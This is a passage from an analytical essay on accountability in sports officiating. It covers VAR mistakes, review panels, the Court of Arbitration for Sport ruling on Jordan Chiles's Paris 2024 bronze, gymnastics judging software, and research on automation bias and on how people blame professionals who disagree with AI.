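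With this wording, England would presumably have said "Goal confirmed", and Hooper, who had just disallowed the goal, would have known before the restart that something was wrong. The referee can then catch a mistake the VAR doesn't know he is making. Confirming the result with the assistant VAR is a weaker safeguard, because two people in the same room can share a misunderstanding. Cook did not object until the replay operator had spoken.

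### What a record needs

The 2023 recording showed where the fault lay because the officials had said the crucial words aloud. Many disagreements with an officiating system leave no such evidence. An assistant referee who was about to keep the flag down might hear an alert and raise it, and nobody else would know that the assistant had disagreed with the system. A league therefore needs a written record of each disputed call, with six entries.

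The record should begin with the official's first call and its time, entered before the official sees or hears any system output. Otherwise, agreement between the official and the system may only mean that the official followed the system. Where alerts reach officials immediately, as at the 2026 World Cup, the record should note whether the official received one before making the call.

The record should first give the system's output with its own timestamp, the measured distance between the ball or player and the line, and the system's typical error. Next, it should give the operating status, because a missing signal is informative only if the system was tracking the ball, and the software version, because an update can change the ruling on an identical play. It should then name who could override the output, and until when. The final ruling should include reasons, and the last entry should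 describe any departure from procedure.

Here is the record for Díaz's goal, as far as the published evidence allows:

| Entry | Tottenham v Liverpool, 30 September 2023 |
|---|---|
| First call | Offside, 34th minute. The assistant flagged and Hooper disallowed the goal before the video check. |
| System output | Onside, from a line on Romero's boot. PGMOL's account gives no clock time or distance. |
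| Status and version | PGMOL reported no malfunction. Operators placed the line by hand. Software version unknown. |
| Who could override | Hooper, on England's advice, until play restarted. After that, nobody. |
| Final ruling and reasons | Offside, no goal. The only reason England gave Hooper was "Check complete". |
| Departures from procedure | England misunderstood the first call and did not consult Cook. Nobody told Hooper about the mistake during the match. |

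Together, the entries show that the output was "onside" and the ruling was "offside", and no reason is given for the difference. If Cook or the operator had entered the first call and the result of the check as they happened, software could have warned the people in the room before the restart. The last row is less certain than it looks because PGMOL described confirming the result with the assistant VAR as an additional step, so England may not have broken any written rule by leaving it out.

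The missing distance did no harm here because Díaz was clearly onside, but it matters when the margin is small. *Semi-Automated Offside Technology in Professional Football* (2025), a preprint by an employee of an explainable-AI company, calls for logging every operator's intervention and giving affected clubs the raw tracking data. Both proposals would make a record like this one easier to check. The preprint's estimate of the systems' total error, 34 cm, is much less convincing. Most of that figure comes from assuming that a single high-definition picture covers the full 68-metre width of the pitch, whereas the actual systems combine several cameras. But without published tests, a club has no better figure to use in reply.

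### The Premier League's incident panel

Since 2022–23, a panel has judged the main incidents of every match. It consists of three former players or coaches, one representative of the Premier League and one of the referees' body, PGMOL (now Pro Ref). According to the Premier League, the league and Pro Ref agree the list of incidents, and the panellists receive video clips before they meet. After a discussion, they vote on whether the referee's decision was correct. If they think it was wrong, they vote on whether the error was clear and obvious enough for the VAR to intervene.

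The panel's full verdicts were private until this season. Deccan Chronicle's *Premier League To Share Independent Body's Review of Referee, VAR Decisions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the league's decision to publish them weekly. The first set, the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026), covers 29 incidents. The panel thought the on-field officials got 26 right, and VARs corrected two of the other three.

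The third was a challenge by Aston Villa's John McGinn on Brighton's Osman. The panel voted 4–1 that the referee should have given a penalty, but 3–2 that the VAR was right not to intervene. By this verdict, the referee was at fault but the VAR was not, and the league is answerable for the high threshold for intervention that left the mistake uncorrected.

Goal's *KMI panel rules Arsenal were wrongly denied penalty against Hull* reports that the panel judged 223 incidents over the first ten rounds of 2026–27 and found 85% of on-field decisions correct, rising to 97% after VAR. It does not explain how the post-VAR figure treats incidents like McGinn's. In Matchweek 1, the rate after VAR was 97% if his challenge counts as a wrong outcome, and 100% if it counts as a correct decision not to intervene.

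The counts for 2025–26, the last full season, come from judgements that BBC Sport saw and Adom Online republished. The panel found 25 VAR errors, up from 18 the season before but below the 31 and 38 of the two earlier seasons. The VAR failed to intervene when it should have in 20 cases, intervened wrongly in three, and gave good advice that the referee rejected in two. The panel decided eight of the 20 missed interventions by a 3–2 vote. If one panellist had voted the other way in each, the total would have been 17, so the rise from 18 to 25 is weak evidence that VARs got worse.

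The same figures give a rough idea of how often referees abandon a correct first decision on a VAR's advice. Over four seasons, the panel found 24 wrong interventions. Referees also rejected a VAR's advice 12 times, and the panel thought nine of those rejections were right. If all the wrong interventions changed the decision, as the three in 2025–26 did, referees received bad advice 33 times and followed it 24 times, or 73%. They rejected good advice only three times. This suggests that referees defer too much, although 33 cases is a small number and the panellists knew what the officials had decided.

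The published verdicts leave out most of what a record needs. Eight of the incidents in Matchweek 1 depended on offside, including a stoppage-time goal by Manchester City's Josko Gvardiol that the assistant had wrongly ruled out. The panel called him "factually onside" but did not give a distance or mention what the offside system had measured. A vote also would not have found the cause of the Díaz mistake, because a panel would have marked the VAR wrong just as it would if he had put the line on the wrong defender.

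### Reports from basketball and recordings from Spain

North America's National Basketball Association (NBA) reviews calls from a shorter part of the game, but in more detail. Since 2015 it has published reports on the last two minutes of close games, normally the day after. The league judges each foul call and each notable decision not to call a foul, and gives a short reason. Sensibly, if reviewers need a zoom or a stopwatch to see an infringement, they mention it but do not count it as an error by the officials.

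These reports leave out nearly all of a 48-minute game, as well as the conversations between officials. A wrongly awarded basket in the first quarter adds as many points as one in the last minute, but only the later one would appear. The reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often referees are wrong, though their narrow coverage makes sense if the aim is to answer the public's questions about a close finish.

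Spain's football federation has concentrated on audio and began releasing VAR recordings in January 2024, at first for incidents that the referee had reviewed on the pitchside monitor. Listeners can hear how the VAR described an incident to the referee, which panel votes and NBA reports don't include. But Hooper never went to the monitor at Tottenham, so the Díaz recording would have stayed private under a policy limited to monitor reviews.

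The federation has been less willing to let others choose what to publish. *Semi-Automated Offside Technology in Professional Football* recounts from press reports that somebody leaked the complete recordings of a match between Real Madrid and Almería, and that police opened an investigation into the source. The preprint's author concludes that the federation cared more about control than accountability. That may be unfair, since an organisation can object to a leak and still publish recordings itself. But when the federation selects the excerpts, outsiders can't tell whether the ones it left out would have been more embarrassing.

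England's Premier League has started releasing more of what its match officials say. According to Sport Resolutions (2026), broadcasters may now replay a referee's conversations with players shortly after one or two incidents in each round, but IFAB's rules exclude incidents that go to the VAR. The league will also publish selected quotations from referees and VARs.

None of these methods changes the result of the match. Liverpool lost to Arsenal on 1 November 2026 after the referee ignored a shirt pull on Alexander Isak. Goal's *Admission* reports that the panel voted 4–1 that Liverpool should have had a penalty and 3–2 that the VAR should have stepped in, but Liverpool gained no points from these findings.

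### Judging the incident before knowing the answer

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who learned the outcome rated it more likely than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known.

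The severity of an outcome can also distort a professional review. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which patients were injured. They prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists' ratings of care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent. A football reviewer who knows that a missed penalty cost a team the title could easily make the same mistake.

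Reviewers should begin with a clip that hides the score and stops before the whistle or flag. Each should watch it alone, then write down a verdict and how confident they are in it. They should see the other angles, the system's output and the officials' decision only after this, and then write a second verdict. The league should keep both verdicts so it can tell how much the extra information changed each reviewer's mind.

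The first clip should run at normal speed. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou of Western University in Canada, writing in Western News, cite a study in which 88 elite referees from five countries gave more severe punishments after watching slow motion. Slow motion is still useful afterwards for checking whether there was contact.

Offside needs a different blind test, because nobody can judge a few centimetres by eye. A second operator can choose the moment of the pass and the relevant defender without seeing the first operator's choices. This would catch mistakes like the one in August 2024, when Spanish officials disallowed a goal by Celta Vigo against Alavés after measuring from the wrong defender.

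The Premier League could easily adopt much of this by collecting each panellist's vote before the meeting. Its panellists currently discuss the incidents before they vote, and its description of the process does not mention hiding the score or the VAR's decision. A completely blind review would be difficult because former players on the panel will have seen the most famous incidents on television. Using reviewers from other countries and mixing in less familiar clips would help.

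A blind reviewer can establish whether a ruling was correct, but to judge whether the official was at fault, reviewers also have to know what the official could see and hear at the time. In the Díaz case, a blind reviewer would have agreed with England that the player was onside and learned nothing about the misunderstanding.

### Checking the calls that nobody disputed

An official and a system can both get the same call wrong, especially if the official has followed the system. A league that reviews only disagreements will miss these errors.

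Suppose that officials and the system agree on 9,500 close calls in a season and disagree on 500. The league reviews all 500 disagreements and a random sample of 300 agreed calls. If reviewers find no mistakes in the sample, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agreed calls were wrong. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) But 1% of 9,500 is 95, so there could still be dozens of mistakes among the agreed calls.

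As with ABS in Korea, the reviewers need evidence that does not come from the system, such as separate cameras.

The Premier League's panel already reviews many calls that the VAR left alone, including 27 of the 29 in Matchweek 1. But the league and Pro Ref choose incidents for their importance, so they are unlikely to pick a foul that nobody noticed. Adding a small random sample from each round would fill that gap.

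### Separating learning from discipline

PGMOL announced its lessons from the Díaz mistake and its action against the officials in the same statement. It removed England and Cook from their remaining matches that weekend and did not appoint them for the next round. It may have had good reasons, since an official who has just made a notorious error could be distracted and might welcome a rest. But people are less likely to admit mistakes to an inquiry that can also take away their work.

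American aviation separates discipline from safety reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots, while NASA, which cannot punish them, has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their contents. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

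A football league could likewise ask investigators who have no say in appointing officials to interview them and find out why a mistake happened. A separate body would decide on discipline using its own evidence. The protection should cover honest lapses such as England's, but not attempts to hide a mistake, like that of the Korean umpires in 2024. It should also cover replay operators, since the Díaz mistake came to light only because one of them questioned a senior colleague.

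The league should expect more reported mistakes at first. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses felt safer reporting them.

The Premier League says it uses its panel to measure officials' performance, and the panel also gives them feedback. According to Head Topics' *Premier League KMI Panel logs joint-record six on-field errors in one weekend*, a partly machine-written article, the results also affect referees' bonuses, though neither the league nor Pro Ref has confirmed this in its published descriptions of the panel. If this is true, a referee has a financial reason to defend a doubtful call instead of discussing it openly.

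Publication can also feel like punishment. Two specialists at the law firm Pinsent Masons warn in *Referees abuse risk attaches to greater VAR transparency, experts warn* that the league's new openness increases the risk of online abuse. The panel's published table identifies the responsible official only as "Referee" or "Assistant Referee". This offers little protection in a televised match, but it keeps attention on the decision. A league could do the same when it publishes a fuller record.

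### Whether the first call should limit the review

Schneider and Zhou proposed in July 2026 that the referee's first call, including a decision to let play continue, should determine what needs reviewing. The VAR would check the replay against that call, and the referee would interpret it in the context of the passage of play.

They were responding to two disallowed goals at the World Cup. Egypt were leading Argentina 1–0 in the round of 16 when Mostafa Ziko scored. After a VAR review, the referee cancelled the goal because earlier in the move Marwan Attia had stepped on an opponent's foot, more than 80 metres away. Argentina won 3–2. In the quarter-final between Norway and England, the referee cancelled a Norwegian goal because Erling Haaland had pushed Elliot Anderson before the corner kick that led to it. The review apparently did not consider that Anderson had been jostling Haaland first.

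The advice to check the replay against a specific call is good. Officials in England failed to do this at Tottenham, and PGMOL then introduced wording that forces the VAR to do it. IFAB's protocol already requires the referee to make a first decision and the VAR to look for a clear error in it.

The first call is much less useful for deciding how far back a review should go. In Egypt's match, the referee let play continue after Attia's challenge and later awarded the goal. If both decisions count as first calls, the VAR can examine either, and the proposal would not have prevented the review. If only the goal counts, the VAR still has to decide which earlier events were part of that goal.

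A stricter version would exclude incidents that no on-field official saw. In the first round of the 2026–27 Premier League season, Aston Villa's Gomes kicked out at an opponent after the ball had gone. The referee did not send him off, but the VAR intervened, and the panel unanimously agreed that it was a red card. If a referee misses such a kick entirely, there is no call to review. IFAB therefore lets VARs raise serious missed incidents, and any new rule would have to keep that exception.

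The original call cannot show which of two offences came first. When a Hull defender held back Arsenal's Kai Havertz in November 2026, the officials gave no penalty because they judged Havertz offside. The panel decided that the holding came first and that Arsenal should have had a penalty. In an Everton match in August, the referee also gave no penalty, and the panel agreed because the offside came before the foul.

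Schneider and Zhou's second test deals with this problem more directly. It would end the review at the point where possession, the players' positions and the chances to challenge for the ball had genuinely reset. Reasonable referees will still disagree about when that happens. Of two former referees who commented on Egypt's goal, Chris Foy saw one continuous attack, while Mark Clattenburg thought the time and distance had broken the connection.

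Their most practical suggestion is for FIFA to publish a note after the match on each important review, giving the time and place of the incident and the reason it still mattered. Even their own article puts Attia's challenge 17 seconds before the goal in one passage and nearly a minute before it in another. An official note could settle the timing, so people would argue only about whether a foul that long before a goal should cancel it.

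## Appealing a result: gymnastics at Paris 2024 and the sports court

A review panel can find that a ruling was wrong without changing the result. Athletes who want the result changed can often appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), an independent tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. Under the Olympic Charter, disputes connected with the Games go only to CAS, and during the Games a temporary division rules within days.

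The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) almost always refuses to correct a match official's decision. It made an exception after a gymnastics final at the 2024 Olympics in Paris, where an official had accepted a request to raise Jordan Chiles's score. The timekeeper's record showed that the request had come four seconds late. The case did not involve AI, but it is relevant to officiating systems because CAS held that it could review the arrangements behind a ruling without second-guessing the official's judgement.

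### The field-of-play rule

At the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, the French boxer Christophe Mendy asked CAS to overturn his disqualification for a low punch. The arbitrators declined to review the referee's decision on a technical rule of boxing. Later panels developed this approach into the field-of-play rule, under which CAS does not correct decisions judges, referees and umpires make when applying the rules of a game.

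CAS's *Arbitral Award* in the Paris case repeats two reasons from an earlier decision: arbitrators are not trained in the rules of every sport, and they did not watch the event. It also cites an American tribunal's concern for finality, since letting losers reopen results would constantly interrupt competitions. The first two reasons depend on the official having what Collins calls the better view, but finality supports the official's authority even when somebody else saw the play more clearly.

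CAS also decided a leading gymnastics case from the 2004 Olympics in Athens. Judges had given the South Korean Yang Tae-young a starting value of 9.9 on the parallel bars, although his routine was worth 10. He finished third in the all-around competition, 0.049 points behind the winner, Paul Hamm, so the missing tenth would have been enough for gold. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) admitted the mistake and suspended the officials responsible, but CAS did not change the result. It held that an error found in hindsight does not justify reversing a result, even if the official admits it. Yang and Hamm still had one apparatus to go after the mistake, and nobody could know how they would have performed with different scores.

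CAS will intervene if the person appealing proves fraud, bias, corruption, bad faith, arbitrariness or, in one panel's words, "equivalent mischief or error of law". These are hard to prove. In 2002 CAS refused to reinstate the South Korean skater Kim Dong-sung, who had finished first in an Olympic short-track race before the referee disqualified him for impeding an opponent. That panel treated "arbitrary" and "bad faith" as the same test, which required evidence of bad faith, normally direct evidence. It held that even a decision no sensible person could have reached would not meet this test.

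### Three gymnasts and one bronze medal

A gymnast's score on the floor combines a difficulty score, for the elements in the routine, with an execution score, for how well she performed them. Judges then subtract penalties, such as a tenth of a point for stepping outside the boundary. Three of the nine finalists in Paris on 5 August 2024 had a claim to third place:

| Gymnast | Difficulty | Execution | Penalty | Total |
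|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Maria Bărbosu (Romania) | 5.8 | 8.000 | 0.1 | 13.700 |
| Sabrina Maneca-Voinea (Romania) | 5.9 | 7.900 | 0.1 | 13.700 |
| Jordan Chiles (United States), first score | 5.8 | 7.866 | none | 13.666 |
| Jordan Chiles, after review | 5.9 | 7.866 | none | 13.766 |

Bărbosu ranked above Maneca-Voinea because the execution score breaks ties, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *4A_510/2024 et 4A_512/2024* (2026), a judgment from the later proceedings. Chiles performed last and was initially fifth. Her coach, Cécile Canqueteau-Landi, questioned the difficulty score, and the Superior Jury, which supervises the judges, raised it by a tenth of a point. That moved Chiles to third while Bărbosu was already celebrating with a Romanian flag.

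The Romanian federation appealed to CAS the next morning. It argued that Chiles's request had come too late and that Maneca-Voinea had never stepped out of bounds. Without the penalty, Maneca-Voinea would have scored 13.800 and beaten both other gymnasts.

### Nobody was checking the time

Under the FIG's rules, a coach may question a difficulty score verbally until the next gymnast's score appears. The last gymnast's coach has one minute after her score appears. The official who receives the request must record the time, and "late verbal inquiries will be rejected".

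Omega, the official timekeeper, recorded Chiles's request at 1 minute 4 seconds. Its report also listed requests for two other gymnasts, at 1:22 and 1:35, but neither had performed last, so the one-minute limit did not apply to them.

Donatella Sacchi, who chaired the Superior Jury, described the procedure to CAS. A coach makes the request to an inquiry officer beside the floor, who enters it on a tablet, and it then appears on Sacchi's tablet. Her tablet showed no warning about Chiles's request, so she assumed it was on time. As far as she knew, however, neither Omega's system nor the inquiry officer checked whether requests were late. When the arbitrators asked who enforced the time limit, the FIG's side answered, "We don't know either, so we're trying to find out." The FIG also could not name the inquiry officer, whom the local organisers had appointed.

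Sacchi had relied on the absence of an alert, as the referee Michael Oliver did at Villa Park. But Oliver's watch was part of a system meant to detect goals, whereas nobody seems to have set up Sacchi's tablet to detect a late request.

The Romanian federation first brought its case against Sacchi alone. It also claimed that the jury had acted in bad faith, because a review of less than 15 seconds was too short for a 90-second routine. CAS ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Sacchi and that the accusation of bad faith should not have been made. The jury had already watched the routine and only had to look again at the disputed element. CAS called Sacchi's assumption "entirely reasonable" and held the FIG responsible for the failure, rather than her or the coach. The FIG had set a strict deadline without making anyone responsible for enforcing it. Sacchi could easily have become a moral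 crumple zone, because she had accepted the request.

The FIG argued that the jury could tolerate a short delay. Its only support was the 90-second limit on floor routines, where judges start deducting points at the 91st second. CAS thought this example helped the other side, because it showed that the FIG wrote a tolerance into its guidance when it wanted one.

### Why CAS changed the result

On 10 August CAS ruled that the request had no effect and restored Chiles's first score. According to CAS (2024), the FIG agreed the same day to amend the results, which put Bărbosu third.

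CAS reasoned that it was not replacing any official's judgement with its own, because no official had considered whether the request was on time. It refused to review Maneca-Voinea's penalty, which it called "a textbook example" of a field-of-play decision. Her coach could also have asked for a review of the penalty during the competition but did not.

Whether a foot crossed a line and whether a minute had passed are both questions of fact. The two claims differed because a judge had ruled on the foot, while nobody had ruled on the time. The distinction is sensible, since a court can only defer to a decision that somebody has made. But it had the awkward result that CAS took away a tenth of a point that the jury believed Chiles had earned and left in place a penalty that may have been wrong.

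The award is also a less secure precedent than it looks. At the hearing, the FIG's lawyer conceded, "If the default is part of the system you have the right to challenge." CAS relied on this concession, which another federation might not make. CAS added that, even if the field-of-play rule had applied, the missing check amounted to "de facto arbitrariness". This is hard to reconcile with the 2002 decision, which treated arbitrariness as another name for bad faith, because CAS found in the Paris case that the gymnasts, the coach and Sacchi had all acted in good faith.

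### The video and the Swiss court

The day after the ruling, USA Gymnastics sent CAS a time-stamped video. The Express Tribune's *Barbosu to be awarded Chiles' Olympic floor bronze* reports that the federation said the video showed the coach first making her request 47 seconds after the score appeared.

The video and Omega's record could both be accurate if the coach spoke at 47 seconds and the officer entered the request at 64. Canqueteau-Landi's testimony counts against such a long gap, because she remembered the officer recording her request "immediately". But she also said everything had happened in a rush and she could not be sure whether she had been in time. The rule sets a deadline for making the request, so a gymnast should not lose a medal because an officer was slow to enter it.

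CPR's *The Olympics Chiles Arbitration Debacle, Part 3*, a hostile commentary, accuses the arbitrators of creating an illusion that everyone agreed on 1:04 instead of making a finding themselves. This is partly unfair, because the FIG had supplied Omega's report even though it was defending Chiles's higher score, and nobody at the hearing disputed the time. But the American side had little chance to check the timing. CAS's earlier messages had not reached Chiles or her federation, and CAS did not reach the US Olympic committee until about 22 hours before the hearing.

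CAS did not reopen the case, so Chiles and USA Gymnastics went to Switzerland's highest court, which can review CAS awards on narrow grounds. In January 2026, the court announced that it had partly overturned the award and told CAS to reconsider the case in light of the recording, which might show that the request was on time (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise*, 2026).

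An independent documentary crew had filmed the footage, and neither Chiles nor her federation knew about it during the CAS hearing, according to Sportlegis' *The Jordan Chiles CAS Award from the Paris Olympics before the Swiss* (2026). The Swiss court therefore did not blame them for producing it late. It also took into account the FIG's "gross negligence" in having no way to enforce the deadline. But it agreed with CAS that the dispute over the time limit was an exception to the field-of-play rule, and it held that CAS was right not to reopen the case on its own initiative.

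Chiles also argued that the president of the CAS panel should not have heard the case because he represented Romania in unrelated investment disputes. He had disclosed this work at the start, and the Swiss court rejected her argument, ruling that she had objected too late and that there was no evident conflict of interest.

Homburger, the law firm that represented Chiles, says this is only the sixth time since 1989 that the Swiss court has granted such a revision of an arbitral award.

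The court did not decide whether the coach had met the deadline. If CAS now finds that she had, Chiles's 13.766 should stand. The case would be harder if a recording cast doubt on Omega's time without establishing the correct one. CAS would then have to decide who bears the burden of proof, and the Romanian side has the weaker position because it brought the claim.

The case was still open in November 2026. Reuters' *Gymnastics-Olympic medallist Barbosu suspended for two years for whereabouts failures* (2026), which is mainly about an unrelated anti-doping case, reports that the parties were exchanging written arguments and had asked for no hearing before May 2027.

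### Sharing the medal

Romania's federation had suggested that all three gymnasts receive a bronze medal. It later said it had never wanted Chiles to lose hers, according to Romania Insider's *Court of Arbitration for Sport dismisses US appeal for gymnastics medal given*. CAS replied that it had to apply the rules unless the parties agreed otherwise, and the FIG refused to agree. The arbitrators added that they would have given all three a medal if they could have decided on fairness alone.

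Sports bodies have awarded two medals for the same place before. The skiers Fanny Smith and Daniela Maier share the bronze from the 2022 Olympic ski cross under a settlement that CAS approved. In 2002 the International Olympic Committee gave a second gold medal to a Canadian figure-skating pair after a judging scandal.

Organisers can always make another medal so that athletes can share a result, but they can't create another place in the next round, and two clubs can't share the league place that Bournemouth lost in 2020. Routine sharing would also encourage anyone who narrowly missed a medal to appeal. In Paris, however, the organiser had caused the problem and none of the gymnasts was at fault, so a shared bronze would have been the fairest outcome.

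Preventing the dispute would have been much easier than resolving it. The FIG could have put a visible countdown at the inquiry desk, had the coach press a button when making a request, and set the tablet to reject any request after 60 seconds. In Yang's case, CAS had already held that a sport should correct officials' errors during the competition, through its own rules.

### The Judging Support System

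Gymnastics has an AI-based officiating system, the Judging Support System, which the Japanese company Fujitsu developed with the FIG. The FIG introduced it at the 2019 world championships and extended it to all ten men's and women's apparatus in 2023. Early versions scanned gymnasts with lasers, but the current one films them with several cameras. Software locates the gymnast's joints in each image and combines the views into a moving three-dimensional skeleton. It then calculates body angles and rotation from the skeleton and compares them with the FIG's scoring code to identify each element and check whether the gymnast completed it.

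Judges still give the scores. At the 2023 championships, they could consult the system when a coach questioned a difficulty score or when judges' marks were too far apart. If the system's result differed from their view, the human jury made the final decision.

The FIG told CAS that the Superior Jury in Paris watched routines live and then on video replay. CAS does not mention the Judging Support System in its award, and nothing in it suggests that the jury consulted the system. The system might have helped the jury decide whether Chiles had earned the extra tenth, but not whether her coach had asked for a review in time.

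Using the system to settle execution scores would be harder. Several judges mark each routine, and the score is the average of the three middle marks. Marks of 7.9, 7.9 and 7.8 would produce Chiles's 7.866. If the third mark had also been 7.9, Chiles would have had 13.700 before any appeal, level with both Romanians. The smallest deduction a judge can make is a tenth of a point, so one judge's view of one minor fault could have made that difference.

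A difference between a judge's score and the system's measurement would not show which was wrong. If the system measured a gymnast's knees as bent by 12 degrees and a judge deducted nothing, the software may have misplaced a joint, or the judge may have missed the fault from her seat. She may also have seen the bend and considered it too slight to penalise. A record of the disagreement should therefore include both the measured angle and the judge's reason, as in the model record for disputed calls. Judges also assess artistry, which can't be measured as an angle.

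### When the ruling comes from a system

Officiating systems weaken some of the reasons for the field-of-play rule. Arbitrators can't recreate what a referee saw at full speed, but they can examine stored tracking data with an engineer's help. Results still need to be final, because the next round might be over by the time a tribunal restored a disallowed goal.

Anisi argues that the rule's exceptions don't fit algorithmic rulings, because only someone with a will can act in bad faith or arbitrarily. But the Paris award shows that CAS can hold a federation responsible for failing to make arrangements without finding that any individual acted in bad faith. By the same reasoning, CAS could ask whether a federation had tested its system, used the settings in its own rules and made sure the system was switched on.

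Wimbledon's untracked game in 2025 is most like the Paris case, because nothing was checking part of the court. The missed goal at Villa Park is less similar, because the system there was running. If a system working normally misplaces a ball by 2 mm, the ruling should be as final as an umpire's honest mistake.

A federation could object by citing a 2021 case in which CAS held that nobody can challenge how officials used a video recording that contributed to a field-of-play decision. Losing teams might also present every wrong output as proof of poor testing, and the exception would then replace the rule. CAS's description of Paris as "a complete failure" to set up a check suggests a workable limit. CAS could intervene when a safeguard required by the rules was missing altogether, but not when the safeguard existed and worked imperfectly.

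The history of the Paris case is a strong argument for finality. The FIG wrote the one-minute limit so that gymnasts would know the result quickly, but enforcing it through the courts will have left them uncertain for at least two years and nine months. If CAS had refused to intervene, and the request really was late, Bărbosu would have lost a medal because of a request the jury should have rejected. But Chiles would have kept a score that the jury thought her routine deserved, and all three gymnasts would have known their final results within a week.

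A tribunal could rule that a federation had broken its own rules, and require it to explain what went wrong and fix the system, without changing the medals. That would do little for the athlete who lost out, but it would let athletes hold the federation to account for a faulty system even when it is too late to change the result fairly.

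## Whom people blame, and what the law asks of human overseers

Wimbledon's umpires and football's video assistant referees are supposed to notice when an officiating system fails. In the 1990s, as airlines automated their cockpits, psychologists began testing how well people notice such failures. They found that people catch far fewer problems when a computer is also monitoring for problems.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flight in which 80 students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who had been checking the gauges all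 along, missed an average of 0.18.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, but on average they followed 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the students without an aid. An aid can therefore raise total accuracy while making people worse at catching its mistakes, and a league that measures only total accuracy will not detect that decline.

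In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students who flew alone. Neither telling students that they must verify each instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display helped. Teaching them about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. These results are a warning to sports that rely on a second official to catch mistakes, such as an assistant VAR or a review official in a booth. The comparison is imperfect because the student co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, whereas monitoring the system is a large part of a review official's job.

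### Whether accountability makes people check

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights, imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

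Pilots probably feel accountable already, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more so. The same is likely true of a referee watched by millions. It also matters what an official is accountable for. The VAR in the Luis Díaz case had been trying to be quick, and more pressure to be quick would have made him less likely to check.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this affects experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate the problem, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias in individuals or teams. Skitka's result suggests that training can still reduce the bias, since her trained students made about a third fewer commission errors. Parasuraman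 and Manzey would expect a tennis umpire to overlook a missing call while also managing the score, the clock, the crowd and two players.

People make the same mistakes with newer AI. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received sound advice throughout scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%. Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, told AJMC (2026), a healthcare journal, that his team had also seen wrong AI output lead radiologists to misread images they had read correctly without it.

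However, automation bias is not universal. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on whether statements were lies. Their judgments differed from the system's much more when its verdict was "lie", especially when it was confident, and they were often wrong to differ. The system's overall accuracy had no detectable effect on the average size of these differences. People may be reluctant to accuse somebody on the basis of a machine's verdict. If so, a referee might readily accept an automated offside call but resist an automated finding that a player had dived.

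### Mock jurors and radiologists

Bernstein's team has also tested how people judge a professional who disagrees with an AI system that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises the experiment, published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after treatment was delayed.

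The researchers kept the radiologist's mistake the same in every version and varied only what jurors heard about AI. In the brain case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when they heard nothing about AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the system had found it.

Disagreement with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than agreement helped. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 260 people, so the drop from 56% to 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly 75% could not.

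Some of the jurors also learned how often the AI's "no abnormality" results were wrong. When the AI had missed the bleeding too, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. According to Bernstein, people who know that AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. He suspects people who don't know this think of AI as magic.

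The jurors may have been reasonable. A warning from a good system is evidence, so a radiologist who dismisses one has acted differently from one who never received it. But how bad it is to dismiss a warning depends on how many of the system's warnings are false. If nine out of ten are, radiologists must dismiss most of them to do their job. Jurors need the error rate to judge the decision fairly, and so do football fans who see an offside animation after an assistant referee has kept the flag down.

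The order of events also affects blame. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had first read the scan alone and then looked again with the AI's result, 52.9% did. The second radiologist made the same mistake, but had visibly taken more care and formed an independent opinion. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses something.

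This is another reason to record an official's first call before the official learns the system's decision, since that record may protect an official who disagreed honestly and turned out to be wrong.

### Doctors who follow or reject advice

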